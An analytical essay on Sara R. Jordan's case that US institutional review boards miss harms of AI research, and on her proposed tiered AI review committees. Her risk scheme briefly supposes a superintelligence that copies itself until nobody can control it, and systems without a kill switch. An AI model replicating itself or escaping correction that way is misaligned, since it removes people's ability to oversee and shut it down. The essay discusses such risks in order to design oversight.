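# Sara R. Jordan's argument that institutional review boards fall short for AI research

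## How research on people, animals and recombinant DNA is reviewed

Sara R. Jordan, a scholar of public administration, argues that the committees that review the ethics of research in the United States, above all institutional review boards (IRBs), miss many of the harms that artificial intelligence research can cause, and that AI needs its own review bodies. According to her staff page at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit that works on data privacy, she taught at the University of Hong Kong from 2007 to 2013 and at Virginia Tech from 2014 to 2020, then became the Forum's Senior Researcher for AI and ethics. By December 2022 she had moved to the consulting firm PwC as Senior Manager for AI governance, according to *Data Sharing for Research* (Jordan, Arledge and colleagues, 2022). She made her case mainly in two texts. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*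 (October 2019) proposed a design for an AI committee, and "Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Review in a Soft Law Environment" followed in December 2021.

The 2019 design draws on three kinds of committee that American research institutions already run. An IRB reviews research on people. An institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) reviews research on animals, and an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different sources. By Jordan's count, there were 11,913 registered IRBs, 1,152 domestic IACUCs and 1,362 IBCs in September 2019. All are local bodies that can delay the start of a project.

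### Research on people

IRBs grew out of a series of abuses. The Nuremberg Code, a response to crimes that Nazi and Japanese officials had committed in the name of research, made the subject's voluntary consent essential. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher described numerous medical experiments that exposed patients to undue risk, usually without telling them. Then the Tuskegee study was exposed. Its researchers had watched syphilis progress for 40 years in a group of Black men, with no outside evaluation and no safeguards. A national commission responded with the Belmont Report, which set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. These principles were not enforceable, but in 1991 the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human-subjects research, established enforceable rules across federal agencies.

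Under these rules, a researcher first writes a protocol. Jordan says it gives the purpose of the study, the reason for choosing these subjects, what will happen to them, how they will consent, and how the researcher will store and share the data. The next step is to sort the project by type and risk. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, exempts some projects, including surveys whose answers nobody can readily trace to the respondent, brief and harmless experiments such as having adults play an online game, and most research on ordinary teaching methods. A few exemptions still require a limited IRB check on privacy.

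Projects outside the exempt categories go to the board. If a study's type is on a published list of low-risk research and the study poses no more than "minimal risk", the chair or another experienced member can approve it alone. Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. In this expedited review, the reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it.

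The full board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It may consult outside specialists, such as a computer scientist if no member is one, but they cannot vote. To approve a study, a majority of the members present must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, and that the selection of subjects is fair. The board also checks consent, privacy and, where appropriate, the plan for monitoring subjects' safety. It can approve the study, require changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. University officials may block an approved study, but they cannot override the board's decision to withhold approval.

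Consent takes up much of this work. Researchers must explain the purpose, procedures, foreseeable risks and possible benefits in understandable language, and must make clear that refusing carries no penalty. Jordan's 2019 summary gives the older list of eight such items. The revised rule, which institutions had to follow from January 2019, adds a ninth for studies that collect identifiable information or samples. Researchers must tell subjects whether someone might remove their identities from the material and reuse it without asking again.

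If a study needed approval from the full board, the board generally reviews it again at least once a year until only data analysis or the collection of routine clinical follow-up data remains. The board can also suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. Jordan writes that researchers who skip review risk a misconduct charge or the retraction of their papers.

### What the Common Rule covers

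Whether any of this review is required depends on two definitions. The Code of Federal Regulations defines "research" as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". This excludes journalism and oral history about particular people, public health surveillance, criminal investigation and authorised national security operations. It may also exclude a company that tests a feature only to improve its own product, since the company may not be seeking generalizable knowledge.

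A living individual can become a "human subject" in two ways. In the first, the researcher obtains information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses them. In the second, which requires no contact, the researcher "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" identifiable private information about the person. Information is private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording them, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could expect it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher knows, or could readily find out, whose it is.

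Discussions of AI and research ethics often rest on an earlier version of the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Receives Grant To Design Ethical Review Process*, a notice about a project on which Jordan collaborated, quotes the wording used before the 2018 revision, which covered a researcher who "obtains" data through contact or "obtains" identifiable private information. The National Academies trace that wording to January 1981. The verbs added in the revision, including "generates", matter for data science. On a plain reading, a researcher whose software identifies the people in anonymous private records has generated identifiable private information, even though nobody supplied a name. The revised rule also requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, with advice from experts in re-identification.

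Even so, much research falls outside these rules. The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so a company that studies its customers with its own money is normally not covered. Agency heads may choose to extend the requirements to other research under their agency's authority.

The second filter is the kind of data. Research that reuses identifiable information is exempt if the information is publicly available. It is also exempt if the researcher records the information in a form that does not readily reveal who the subjects are, and neither contacts nor re-identifies them. If the identities are not readily discoverable when the researcher receives the records, analysing them does not involve human subjects, so it needs no exemption. These tests concern the source and form of the data, not what the researcher means to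 build with it.

The Future of Privacy Forum gives much the same reasons why IRBs do not review much of the research on corporate data, but the one it adds, that the data "has been previously collected", is too broad. The rule can still cover a federally funded study that uses data collected earlier. A researcher who reuses private records with names attached is still studying human subjects, and needs one of the exemptions or an IRB's approval.

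The rules also limit which harms a board considers when a study does reach it. Under §46.111(a)(2) of the Code of Federal Regulations, an IRB weighing risks against benefits should not consider "possible long-range effects" of applying what the study finds. The regulation gives the effect of research on public policy as an example. The same paragraph has the board count "the importance of the knowledge" in a study's favour, so a board may consider the value of what the world will learn but not the harm that might follow when somebody uses that knowledge. Much of Jordan's complaint about AI research starts from this exclusion.

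The clause allows IRBs to consider the welfare of people other than subjects. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, the advisory committee on human research protections at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommended that boards also identify and try to minimise risks to living people whom a study exposes to harm without enrolling them. It added that many IRBs regularly consider such risks. The recommendation covers bystanders to an experiment, but probably not someone denied a loan years later by a system developed from that experiment. It was only advice, and the consumer group Public Citizen reports that the Trump administration disbanded the committee in the spring of 2025 and cut the federal office that oversees IRBs to about 10 staff, compared with about 40 when fully staffed.

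The rule may soon cover less research, because HHS is considering a revision that would clarify terms and expand exemptions. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, lists the revision at the proposed-rule stage. In October 2026, Avi Blizovsky (2026) noted in the Hebrew-language *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Human Research* that the department's agenda entry did not give the full wording of the new exemptions, so nobody could yet tell which studies would become exempt.

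### Research on animals

IACUCs have a separate history, which began when veterinarians in Chicago organised the first animal care boards between 1960 and 1963. Congress passed the Animal Welfare Act in 1966, the same year that a *Life* magazine article caused an outcry by comparing animal research facilities to concentration camps. The committees work from three principles: replace animals with other methods where possible, reduce the number used, and refine procedures so that the animals suffer less. They oversee the animals' treatment from housing and handling to a painless death. Jordan is most interested in who sits on the committees. Veterinarians hold real power on an IACUC as experts who speak for animals, which cannot speak or consent for themselves, and she wants an AI committee to include people with comparable technical knowledge.

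### Research on recombinant DNA

Biosafety committees are the closest precedent for what Jordan proposes, partly because scientists started the process. In the early 1970s, researchers working with recombinant DNA worried that altered organisms might escape or behave unpredictably. After a small conference on nucleic acids, some of them called for a voluntary moratorium on their own work. The pause of 1974–75 was followed by a system of local institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) under guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research.

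An IBC starts from the material. The system sorts organisms and toxins into four risk groups according to how severe the harm could be and whether prevention or treatment exists. Reviewers look at such things as virulence, infectious dose, route of spread and the availability of a vaccine, and group 4 gets the closest scrutiny. A separate scale of six review levels then classifies what the researcher plans to do. Jordan set the levels out in 2019 with these examples:

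| Section of the NIH Guidelines | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug where this could make a disease harder to control | IBC and NIH Director must both approve |
| III-B | Cloning a toxin of which under 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight is a lethal dose in half of cases | IBC approves; NIH reviews containment |
| III-C | Transferring recombinant genetic material into a human participant | IBC and IRB approve; NIH reviews before enrolment |
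| III-D | Making heritable changes to an animal's genome at the second containment level or above | IBC approves before work starts |
| III-E | Making heritable changes to rodents at the lowest containment level | Researcher notifies IBC as work starts |
| III-F | Buying or transferring genetically modified rodents | Exempt |

The categories appeal to Jordan because they are specific. A biologist can look up a planned experiment and know in advance who must approve it. IRBs, by contrast, have to judge risk study by study, and she cites research finding that vague standards lead different boards to make very different demands. However, someone has to write the list of categories and keep it current, in a field where people agree reasonably well on what makes an organism dangerous.

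IBCs also need at least five members, but two must come from outside the institution, while an IRB needs only one outside member. Institutions that do large-scale or high-containment work must include a biosafety officer on the committee.

Some IBCs may also review work with dangerous pathogens and toxins for dual use, the chance that results with a beneficial purpose could also serve a harmful one. The federal policy Jordan quotes covers life-sciences research that people could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. It singles out experiments such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment, widening the range of hosts it can infect, or recreating an extinct one. In this review, IBCs consider how knowledge might later be applied, which §46.111 bars an IRB from doing.

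### From the RAC to NExTRAC

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), a national committee dating from the mid-1970s, sat above the local committees. Its 15 members held public hearings on individual projects when a local committee or NIH thought the scientific, ethical or legal concerns needed more scrutiny. It oversaw the arrival of synthetic insulin and the first trials of gene therapy, according to a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. In April 2019 NIH turned it into the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC).

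The committee's role changed along with its name. Under the charter on NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page, it advises the NIH Director on emerging biotechnologies when NIH requests advice. The charter gives it no duty to review individual projects and no power to approve or stop them. This version dates from 2025, so it does not directly prove what powers the committee had in 2019, but the four reports on the page, from December 2020 onwards, are consistent with it. They cover the committee's own working framework, gene drives, data science and public engagement in clinical research.

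Jordan is inconsistent on this point. In her historical account, she places the RAC's project hearings before April 2019. But a few pages later she treats NExTRAC as a working federal check on risky projects, with hearings and decisions in the Federal Register, and offers it as the model for a national AI committee. The RAC did what she describes, and it had given up that role six months before her paper appeared.

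NExTRAC has since closed too. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, told its members of the closure by email in May 2025. Abrams (2026), in *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, dates the termination to June 2025 and reports that the federal database of advisory committees lists cost-cutting as the reason. The charter put the annual cost at about $208,000, plus roughly the same again for staff. The members last met on 29 September 2025, when, according to NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025), they heard a draft report on involving the public in clinical research. Yet the charter on the NIH page has a filing date of 24 September, five days before that meeting, and would ordinarily run for two years. NIH may have renewed it only so that the committee could finish the report, which came out in November.

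## The harms Jordan says human-subjects review misses

Jordan sets out the problem most fully in a few paragraphs of her December 2021 article. They belong to a discussion of who could govern AI, and she does not number her steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Review boards assume that researchers can neutralise the risks of a study by building in controls at the start.
2. Boards therefore deal only with risks that somebody can identify beforehand and an outside body can manage. They look at a study before it begins and while it is running.
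3. That leaves out risks to later generations, to "secondary" people with no connection to the study, and to society, since these show up afterwards or take imagination to foresee.
4. In AI research, harm can also begin before the study does, when somebody puts the data set together.
5. Boards that work this way will therefore miss harms at both ends of an AI project.

Jordan does not state the conclusion so flatly. She ends by asking where a risk-based review should begin.

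Jordan gives brief examples of early harm. Researchers who build a data set to test a new algorithm may do "dignitary" harm to the people in it by treating them with less respect than they are owed, even if they lose no money and suffer no injury. Researchers who run an old data set through new software may expose private information through unnoticed leaks.

How early this harm comes depends on when the research starts. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), the HHS committee that advised boards to look out for non-subjects, addressed AI in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). The document treats data collection as research whenever it is part of the research proposal, so a board could review the plan before anyone gathers any data. Jordan's point about timing is stronger for data collected earlier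 for another purpose, which much AI research uses.

### Data reuse

SACHRP's examples are medical records and social media posts. Nobody collected them for research, so no board reviewed the collection. When AI researchers use them later, the work is often exempt because the posts are publicly available or names have been removed from the records. Patients have to give information to get care, so they never had a real choice about contributing it. The exemptions date from before big data and AI were common, and SACHRP concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses.

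Jordan made a similar remark in 2021, when she wrote that the revision of the Common Rule had taken almost three years and still did not address uses of data for AI. This suggested to her that regulators were struggling to keep up. She is right that the revision set no terms for training data. It did add "generates" to the definition of a human subject and promise regular re-examination of what "identifiable" means, and both changes bear on AI. But SACHRP called that re-examination overdue in 2022, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in April that research on nonidentifiable information was still outside the rule.

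A study can easily fall outside the rules, as Iris Jenkins of Virginia Tech showed at a workshop run by the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal office that oversees IRBs. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) records her four scenarios, all about eating. In the first, researchers give people one meal in front of the television and another without it, which is human-subjects research. It still is in the second, where a robot teaches some of the participants about food. In the third, researchers use old data without names to train an algorithm to predict how much a person will eat while watching. They may say that they are only training an algorithm and that no human subjects are involved. In the fourth, they start with named records, remove the names, and may argue that the study is not "about" anyone. Even if a board disagrees, that study may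 be exempt. Jenkins thought that boards probably do not handle such cases consistently.

SACHRP had already rejected two of these arguments. In its view, building an algorithm for use beyond the original data is research, much like developing a diagnostic test, and regulators never meant the words "about whom" to create a separate requirement. Boards did not have to follow this advice.

Identifiability is the harder problem. Benjamin Silverman, who chairs an IRB at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, told the OHRP workshop that AI can identify a person by matching patterns across seemingly unrelated data sets, so removing names may give a false sense of security. SACHRP asked whether AI lets researchers create "virtual subjects". If software can infer private facts about people from patterns in data, research that uses it may differ little from a study of identifiable records, yet the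 rules treat the two differently.

Sending more of this work to a review board might not change much. SACHRP expected most AI studies of existing data to count as minimal risk and qualify for expedited review. It also expected boards to waive consent for most of these studies, because researchers could not practicably ask everyone in a large data set.

### Downstream effects

Jordan says review neglects later harm because an outside board cannot manage it. She does not base this on the Common Rule's clause on long-range effects, which her 2019 summary of the criteria for IRB approval leaves out. Other critics make that clause central to their arguments. Megan Doerr, of the research organisation Sage Bionetworks, and Sara Meeder, who runs human research protections at a New York hospital, argue in *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm* (2022) that the clause unnecessarily stops boards from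 considering harm to groups.

They cite a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a leading AI system for assessing patients' health risks, which used the cost of care to help find the sickest patients. Black patients have had unequal access to care, so the system consistently underestimated how ill they were. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5. A system like this can disadvantage a patient whose own records were never in the data, and neither consent nor removing names would protect her.

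The example supports Jordan's claim that boards miss such harms but weakens her explanation. A reviewer who knew the field could have asked beforehand whether cost was a fair measure of illness, and the developers could have chosen another measure. Some downstream harm is hard to foresee, but this kind is manageable, and boards disregard it because the regulation requires them to.

SACHRP expected most boards to read the clause as ruling out protection against profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. It also found that the consent rules require researchers to tell subjects about likely benefits to themselves "or to others", but only about risks to the subjects. Leaving out risks to others matters more in AI research than in a drug trial, because the most important harms of AI research fall on groups.

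Some professionals told Doerr and Meeder that the clause is absolute, while others thought that "should not", unlike "cannot", leaves boards some discretion. Doerr and Meeder recommended a survey of IRBs because little is known about how they apply the clause.

### Dual use

In 2019 Jordan extended the idea of "dual use research of concern" to AI. She gave three examples: systems designed to watch or constrain people, even if their developers first meant them for peaceful purposes or domestic policing; tools that make existing weapons more capable; and wearable or implanted devices that alter soldiers' cognitive readiness. She wrote that such work "will trigger" concerns under the federal dual use policy, which some biosafety committees apply. This is doubtful as a description of the policy, which covers only life-sciences research and so would not cover surveillance software. It makes more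 sense as a proposal for what an AI committee should review.

An IRB would have jurisdiction over part of this work. If a federal agency funded a trial of an implant on volunteers, a board would weigh the medical and psychological risks to them, but not what an army might do with thousands of working implants. The board might never review surveillance software that researchers developed from existing public footage.

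Biosafety committees already review some biological research for misuse, so at least one kind of American board tries to manage harm that outsiders might later cause. Jordan overlooked this when she generalized about review boards in 2021, but the precedent helps her case for a new committee.

### The photographs used by IBM and Ever

In 2019 NBC News reported that IBM and the photo app Ever had used people's pictures for face recognition. Kaye's *A push for meaningful corporate data research ethics reviews is underway* discusses both cases and a Future of Privacy Forum project on ethics review in companies. The Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, told Kaye that a wide range of testing and collecting was "falling in the gap".

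In 2013 Jessamyn West, a librarian in rural Vermont, posted a picture on Flickr that later became part of IBM's data set. It showed a friend's family eating ice cream, and its Creative Commons licence let others reuse it. No researcher was involved in posting it, so an IRB had nothing to review. The following year, according to CBS News' *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI*, researchers at Flickr and Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released a list of 100 million Flickr photos for others to study. An IRB had no jurisdiction over that work unless a federal agency supported it.

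IBM researchers drew about a million faces from the list to help make face recognition fairer. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) compared eight existing collections by skin colour and found that six consisted of more than 80% lighter-skinned faces. They annotated each face in the new set with measurements of its proportions and symmetry, its skin colour, and estimates of age and gender.

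An IRB comes closest to having jurisdiction at this step, because IBM published the work for other scientists and, as Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reported, defended the project as research rather than commerce. Calling it research makes the lack of ethics review look worse, but doesn't bring it under the Common Rule, which did not require board review if IBM paid for the work itself.

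Suppose instead that a university had done the same thing with a federal grant. SACHRP considered almost this case and concluded that a face scraped from a website is "about" the person it shows. The study would probably still have avoided full review, because either the photographs were not private information or the exemption for publicly available data would have covered them. West's friends, who had not posted the picture themselves, would have had no say.

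IRBs have less oversight of the later steps. Illinois residents alleged that other companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, later used the data set. A company using it with its own money would not need a board's approval, and deploying a finished system in a shop or a police force is usually not research. Even if a board had reviewed IBM's project, it could not have counted such uses against the project without violating the long-range-effects clause.

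West told CNN, in a report CBS News carried, that she would have felt differently if anybody had asked. She could get her pictures removed only by emailing IBM. The lawsuits established little for the people in the photographs. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that the Illinois suits against IBM and the face recognition company FaceFirst ended by agreement, and that Microsoft and Amazon won without a trial. It says Google also won without a trial, but Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* describes a settlement.

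Users of the Ever app stored their pictures in private accounts, so the exemption for public data would not have applied. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the app's maker, Everalbum, extracted millions of faces from users' photos between September 2017 and August 2019. It combined them with public data sets and used the results to develop face recognition, including a service it sold to businesses. A federally funded laboratory that did this with named accounts would have needed another exemption or an IRB's approval. Everalbum was a private company improving a product, so it probably fell outside the Common Rule, because it had no federal support and may not have been seeking generalizable knowledge.

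Consumer law did apply to Everalbum. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it used face recognition and about deleting their photos. The final settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had built from users' pictures. But the FTC's case came after the harm, and it was about deception, so a company that had been open about its plans might have been free to go ahead.

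Both cases support Jordan's claim that people can feel wronged by the making of a data set, whatever happens next. But the first obstacle to IRB review in each was probably private funding, which has nothing to do with timing or with AI. A new committee covering the same research as an IRB would not have reviewed them either. Asking for consent could also have undermined IBM's effort to reduce bias. Silverman warned at the OHRP workshop that people who agree to take part in research are not representative, so data sets limited to them could make algorithms more biased.

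### A deliberate limit

The drafters of the Common Rule may have wanted boards to stay out of these questions. Doerr and Meeder traced the long-range-effects clause to the national commission behind the Belmont Report. Reports and interviews suggest that researchers feared boards would block vital work for the sake of the public good. Albert Jonsen, a member of the commission, later said that strengthening the principle of justice risked making "a community good" the justification for research, which he called a slippery slope. He was not discussing the clause, so the evidence is indirect.

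The fear is reasonable, because almost any advance in machine learning could conceivably be used for harm, and a board that could refuse a study on that ground would have great power and little guidance. If the limit was deliberate, Jordan cannot treat the gap as an oversight. The harms still go unreviewed, but she needs a reason to think AI reviewers could tell serious risks from speculative ones.

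Practice in other countries offers some support for Jordan's argument. According to *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025), the United States is the only country that prohibits research ethics committees from considering downstream consequences. Committees elsewhere evidently function without the ban, though we can't tell from this how well they predict those consequences.

### Why not widen the IRB?

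The simplest remedy would be to add the missing questions to IRB review. Eric Mah of the University of California, San Diego, who then sat on SACHRP, told the OHRP workshop that he worried about "mission creep" in boards that are already overworked and may not understand the technology. Waeiss and colleagues share Jordan's concern about harm to groups but oppose widening IRBs' role for much the same reason. They add that members get too little training and there is still no strong evidence that complying with IRBs protects participants.

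Jordan's own history of IRBs also suggests that adding the future of society to their duties would repeat earlier problems. She wrote in 2021 that boards designed for clinical research had to take on social and behavioural studies without much outside guidance. Many began to pursue risks to identity and information as aggressively as physical ones. Institutions set up more boards, some boards changed their make-up as they went along, and critics accused them of policing new methods, fussing over the wording of consent forms and ticking boxes. But she blames vague rules and the lack of an authority to define the boards' scope, and a new AI committee with an equally vague remit would be just as vulnerable to these problems.

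Some institutions are expanding what their boards review. Marymount University requires IRB review of any research that uses AI, whether or not it involves human subjects, though most projects may qualify for exemption (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*). Someone therefore looks at every project, but the board has little chance to change the ones it exempts. PRIM&R, a research ethics association, is working with a group of institutions through the *Big Data IRB Collaborative* to draft guidance on scope and identifiability. In health care, Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) propose matching oversight to a project's maturity and its potential effect on people, which is one answer to Jordan's question about when review should begin.

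Before it closed, SACHRP warned that leaving the problem to individual institutions would make protection inconsistent, and it wanted many of the foreseeable harms handled at the federal level.

Kevin McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the OHRP workshop that surprisingly few AI projects with human participants go through an IRB. Boards could close part of the gap by reviewing more of these studies, and reviewing them better, without new rules or a change in their scope.

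Group harm is different because the IRB's usual tools do not fit it. A board protects people largely by making sure they can refuse to join a study, but someone who refuses is still exposed to its results if enough similar people agree. Waeiss and colleagues also point out that a board would first have to decide which group is at risk, and that an algorithm may sort people into groups nobody had recognised before. Doerr and Meeder note that people in such groups may not think of themselves as members. A board could hardly consult such a group before the study, since its members would not yet know they belonged to it.

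## The review bodies Jordan proposed

By 2019 several scholars had called for ethical oversight of AI and robotics, including the law professor Ryan Calo, who wanted a Federal Robotics Commission. Jordan complained that these scholars had skipped practical questions, such as who would sit on a review board, which projects it would see and whether it could stop them. She proposed an AI research review committee (AIRC) in each research institution, with powers like those of existing review committees, and a federal committee (F-AIRC) above them for the riskiest projects. She later helped the Future of Privacy Forum develop the Ethical Data Use Committee (EDUC), which could only give advice.

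### The AI research review committee

An AIRC would answer narrow questions about what harm a specific project might do and how great the risk is. Jordan wants it to consider people in general, animals, the natural environment and national security, whereas an IRB looks mainly at study participants. The AIRC should not judge a project's technical feasibility, criticise its methods or rule on the overall value of AI research. It should also not review basic research that might one day relate to AI.

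These limits partly ease the old fear that reviewers would block good research in the name of the public good. But Jordan does not say how far ahead the committee should look, so a reviewer asked about risks to "human well-being" could count harms one step away from the project or ten steps away.

Jordan takes from IRBs the idea of a short statement of principles, like the Belmont Report. She also wants institutions to give the government a formal assurance that they will follow the rules, because merely registering a committee commits them to little. A public registry, modelled on clinical trial registries, would show where each project is taking place, how long it will last and who is paying. Jordan argues that this need not expose companies' algorithms or data, since drug companies register their trials and still protect their secrets.

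Jordan takes the idea for the committee's AI experts, whom she calls "robot veterinarians", from animal committees. One member would speak "for" AI as its capabilities grow, and once AI systems were autonomous enough, she would let them represent themselves. She also foresees AI helping to review AI research. These two roles could conflict, because an AI member appointed to defend the interests of AI systems might not be a neutral reviewer.

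Biosafety committees provide the risk categories, the attention to national security and the route to a federal body.

An AIRC would have at least seven human members with expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one from the community with no tie to the institution. Biosafety committees have a larger outside presence. Jordan reserves no seat for a lawyer, an ethicist or a social scientist, although many of the harms that worry her are social. The committee's links to the institution's other boards might make up for some of these gaps.

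Researchers would apply on a form. At a minimum, they would describe:

- the research team and its expertise
- the system they plan to produce and anybody who will interact with it
- the expected risks and benefits
- where the project will run and for how long
- network access and cybersecurity
- ties to industry and other conflicts of interest
- how they will disseminate the results
- any dual use, or compliance with import and export rules

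Jordan's list has no entry for the data the system learns from. This is a serious omission, because Jordan later argued, in 2021, that harm can begin when someone assembles a data set. A committee could still ask about the data, but a researcher could fill in every item on the list without mentioning that the training photographs came from strangers.

The F-AIRC would review only projects that a local committee referred to it under set criteria. Congress would have to authorise it explicitly to review projects regularly and to work with bodies such as the federal office that oversees IRBs. It would also need ties to defence experts and the national laboratories. Jordan leaves open whether the agency running the whole system should be an independent commission, part of the White House science office or a unit of the Office of Research Integrity.

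### Risk groups and levels of review

Jordan sorts AI systems into four risk groups by asking, as biosafety experts do, how severe the harm could be and whether anyone can prevent or remedy it. A group 1 system poses no threat to the decision-making or welfare of people or animals. Her example is software that predicts how well a player will do and adjusts a game to match. Group 2 systems could interfere with decision-making or welfare to a limited extent if nobody takes precautions in time. For example, autocorrect might make people worse at writing, or a diagnostic program might leave doctors less able to diagnose without it.

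The interference from group 3 systems could be significant and could extend to people's sense of who they are, so developers should work on countermeasures alongside the system. Jordan's example is AI that forms emotional bonds, as in the film *AI*. Group 4 systems could do irreparable damage, and effective countermeasures are a long way off. For this group she imagines a superintelligence that copies itself until nobody can control it.

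Her separate scale for autonomous systems is based mostly on how much people may come to depend on them. A robot vacuum cleaner is in group 1. Group 2 includes "Level 3" cars, which drive themselves but may need a person to take over. Some users may come to depend on these cars, but remedies are well developed. "Level 4" cars, which can drive without a person ready to take over, are in group 3 because dependence is likely and the remedies may be at an early stage. Group 4 contains fully autonomous humanoid robots. People might depend on them totally, and there is no known remedy.

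The risk group and the planned activity together determine the level of review:

| Review | Risk groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AIRC and F-AIRC | 3 and 4 | Deploying a system that lacks a reliable means of correction or shutdown |
| AIRC, with F-AIRC advice and possibly an IRB or IBC | 3 | Studying a new computer vision system in ordinary driving |
| AIRC and either IRB or IACUC approval, with F-AIRC advice | AI 2 and 3; autonomous 3 | Piloting a self-correcting algorithm with healthy volunteers |
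| AIRC approval before the start | 2 | First tests of an autonomous consumer product, with no human or animal contact |
| AIRC notified before the start | 1 | Reverse engineering an existing system in a laboratory |
| Exempt | None given | Buying a commercial system to study it |

The lower levels work much as they do in biosafety. A researcher testing a group 2 AI system needs the AIRC's approval, and must also go to an IRB if volunteers take part.

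Group 3 is more confusing because it appears at three levels. The top level lists groups 3 and 4, and then the deployment of systems without a means of correction or a "kill switch". If either condition is enough, every group 3 project belongs at the top, and the next two levels have no group 3 work to cover. If a project must meet both, the top level covers only such deployments, and a laboratory study of a group 4 system has no level.

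Her examples do little to settle such doubts. Of the four she gives for groups 3 and 4 on the two scales, companies were already testing only one in 2019, the Level 4 car. People have since become attached to chatbots, which makes the group 3 example more plausible, but a committee would need many more real cases to classify projects consistently.

### Face recognition and a language model

Jordan did not classify either of the two projects below. What follows is an analysis of how her wording would apply to them.

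IBM's collection of Flickr faces is hard to classify because it is a data set, and the risk groups classify programs and systems. A committee could consider the face recognition that others might build with it, but then the risk group would depend on the use. Software that unlocks a phone might be in group 1, while a police system that identifies the wrong suspect could harm somebody's welfare enough for group 3. None of the definitions mentions privacy or dignity, so reviewers would have to treat the complaint of the people in the photographs as a matter of "welfare".

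The dual-use rule applies more clearly to some face recognition. Jordan wants an AIRC, preferably the federal one, to review dual-use work, including any system designed for surveillance. A university laboratory building such a system would therefore face review regardless of its risk group. IBM's project, which had the stated aim of reducing bias, might not have needed review under this rule. It is less clear whether the rule would cover Ever's service for businesses.

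Jordan also doesn't settle whether private companies would need an AIRC. If Congress applied the new rules only to federally funded research, both face-recognition projects would again fall outside the rules.

A different problem is that people may use the same general-purpose language model to correct their spelling, help diagnose a patient or keep them company. By Jordan's examples, the first two uses belong in group 2 and the third perhaps in group 3. The committee must choose a group when the research begins, before the developers can know most of the uses that people will find. A pathogen is easier to classify because its virulence does not depend much on what the researcher plans to do with it.

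The committee could classify such a model by its developers' stated purpose, which would often put it in group 2, where approval is local. Or it could classify the model by its worst plausible use, which would send almost every such model to the F-AIRC. Jordan thinks the number and range of AI projects might overwhelm a single federal body. In her design, staff track amendments, so the committee could review a project again if the researchers changed their plans, but not if someone else found a new use for the finished model.

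The scheme is clearer about two things people do with language models. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They can then no longer correct or shut down every copy, so the release needs review by both committees if the lack of a kill switch is enough by itself to require it. By contrast, a researcher who buys access to a commercial model to study it is exempt. That is sensible for a study of the model's grammar, but the exemption also seems to cover a study of how to make the model help with a crime, unless somebody invokes the dual-use rule.

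These results suggest that Jordan's categories suit systems with one known function, such as a self-driving car. For a general-purpose model, the committee would have to make the kind of open-ended judgement that she wanted the categories to replace.

### Dangers that Jordan concedes

Jordan acknowledges that her committee could have the same problems as older ones. Rigid procedures could produce a bureaucracy that limits researchers' freedom and adds time and cost to their grants. Well-meaning institutions could get into trouble for a single lapse in following the rules. She also warns that efforts to avoid such problems have led to politicised boards, stacked membership and capture by powerful interests.

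A committee made up mainly of AI experts is especially at risk of capture by industry, because many of its members may have worked for companies with a stake in its decisions. Jordan would have applicants disclose their industry ties, but she does not list the same duty for committee members.

Jordan expects frustrated researchers to flout the rules if a committee doesn't have enough money or the power to investigate and enforce. She also fears that a board under a weak agency would have too little power to back up its judgements. She says researchers need a way to appeal, or they will call the process unfair, but her list of minimum requirements doesn't include one.

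Jordan leaves liability unresolved. Each institution would name an official to take responsibility for its AIRC, and in principle that person could face a fine or jail for approving a dangerous project or failing to send it to the federal level. But several boards may share jurisdiction over a project. If a system that learns for itself then causes harm, it is hard to say whether the researcher, the official or the boards are to blame. She asks for more legal and ethical research on this question, and on whether international bodies such as ISO and IEEE should set the standards, since much AI research crosses borders.

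### The Ethical Data Use Committee

The EDUC began with a grant from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropy founded by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. The Future of Privacy Forum was to design an ethics review process for research on data that companies share with academics. In its announcement, the Forum cited Jordan's AIRC as one possible model, but expected companies to worry about trade secrets and bad publicity. It also doubted that a corporate setting could reproduce an IRB, whose decisions are final and whose members include tenured professors.

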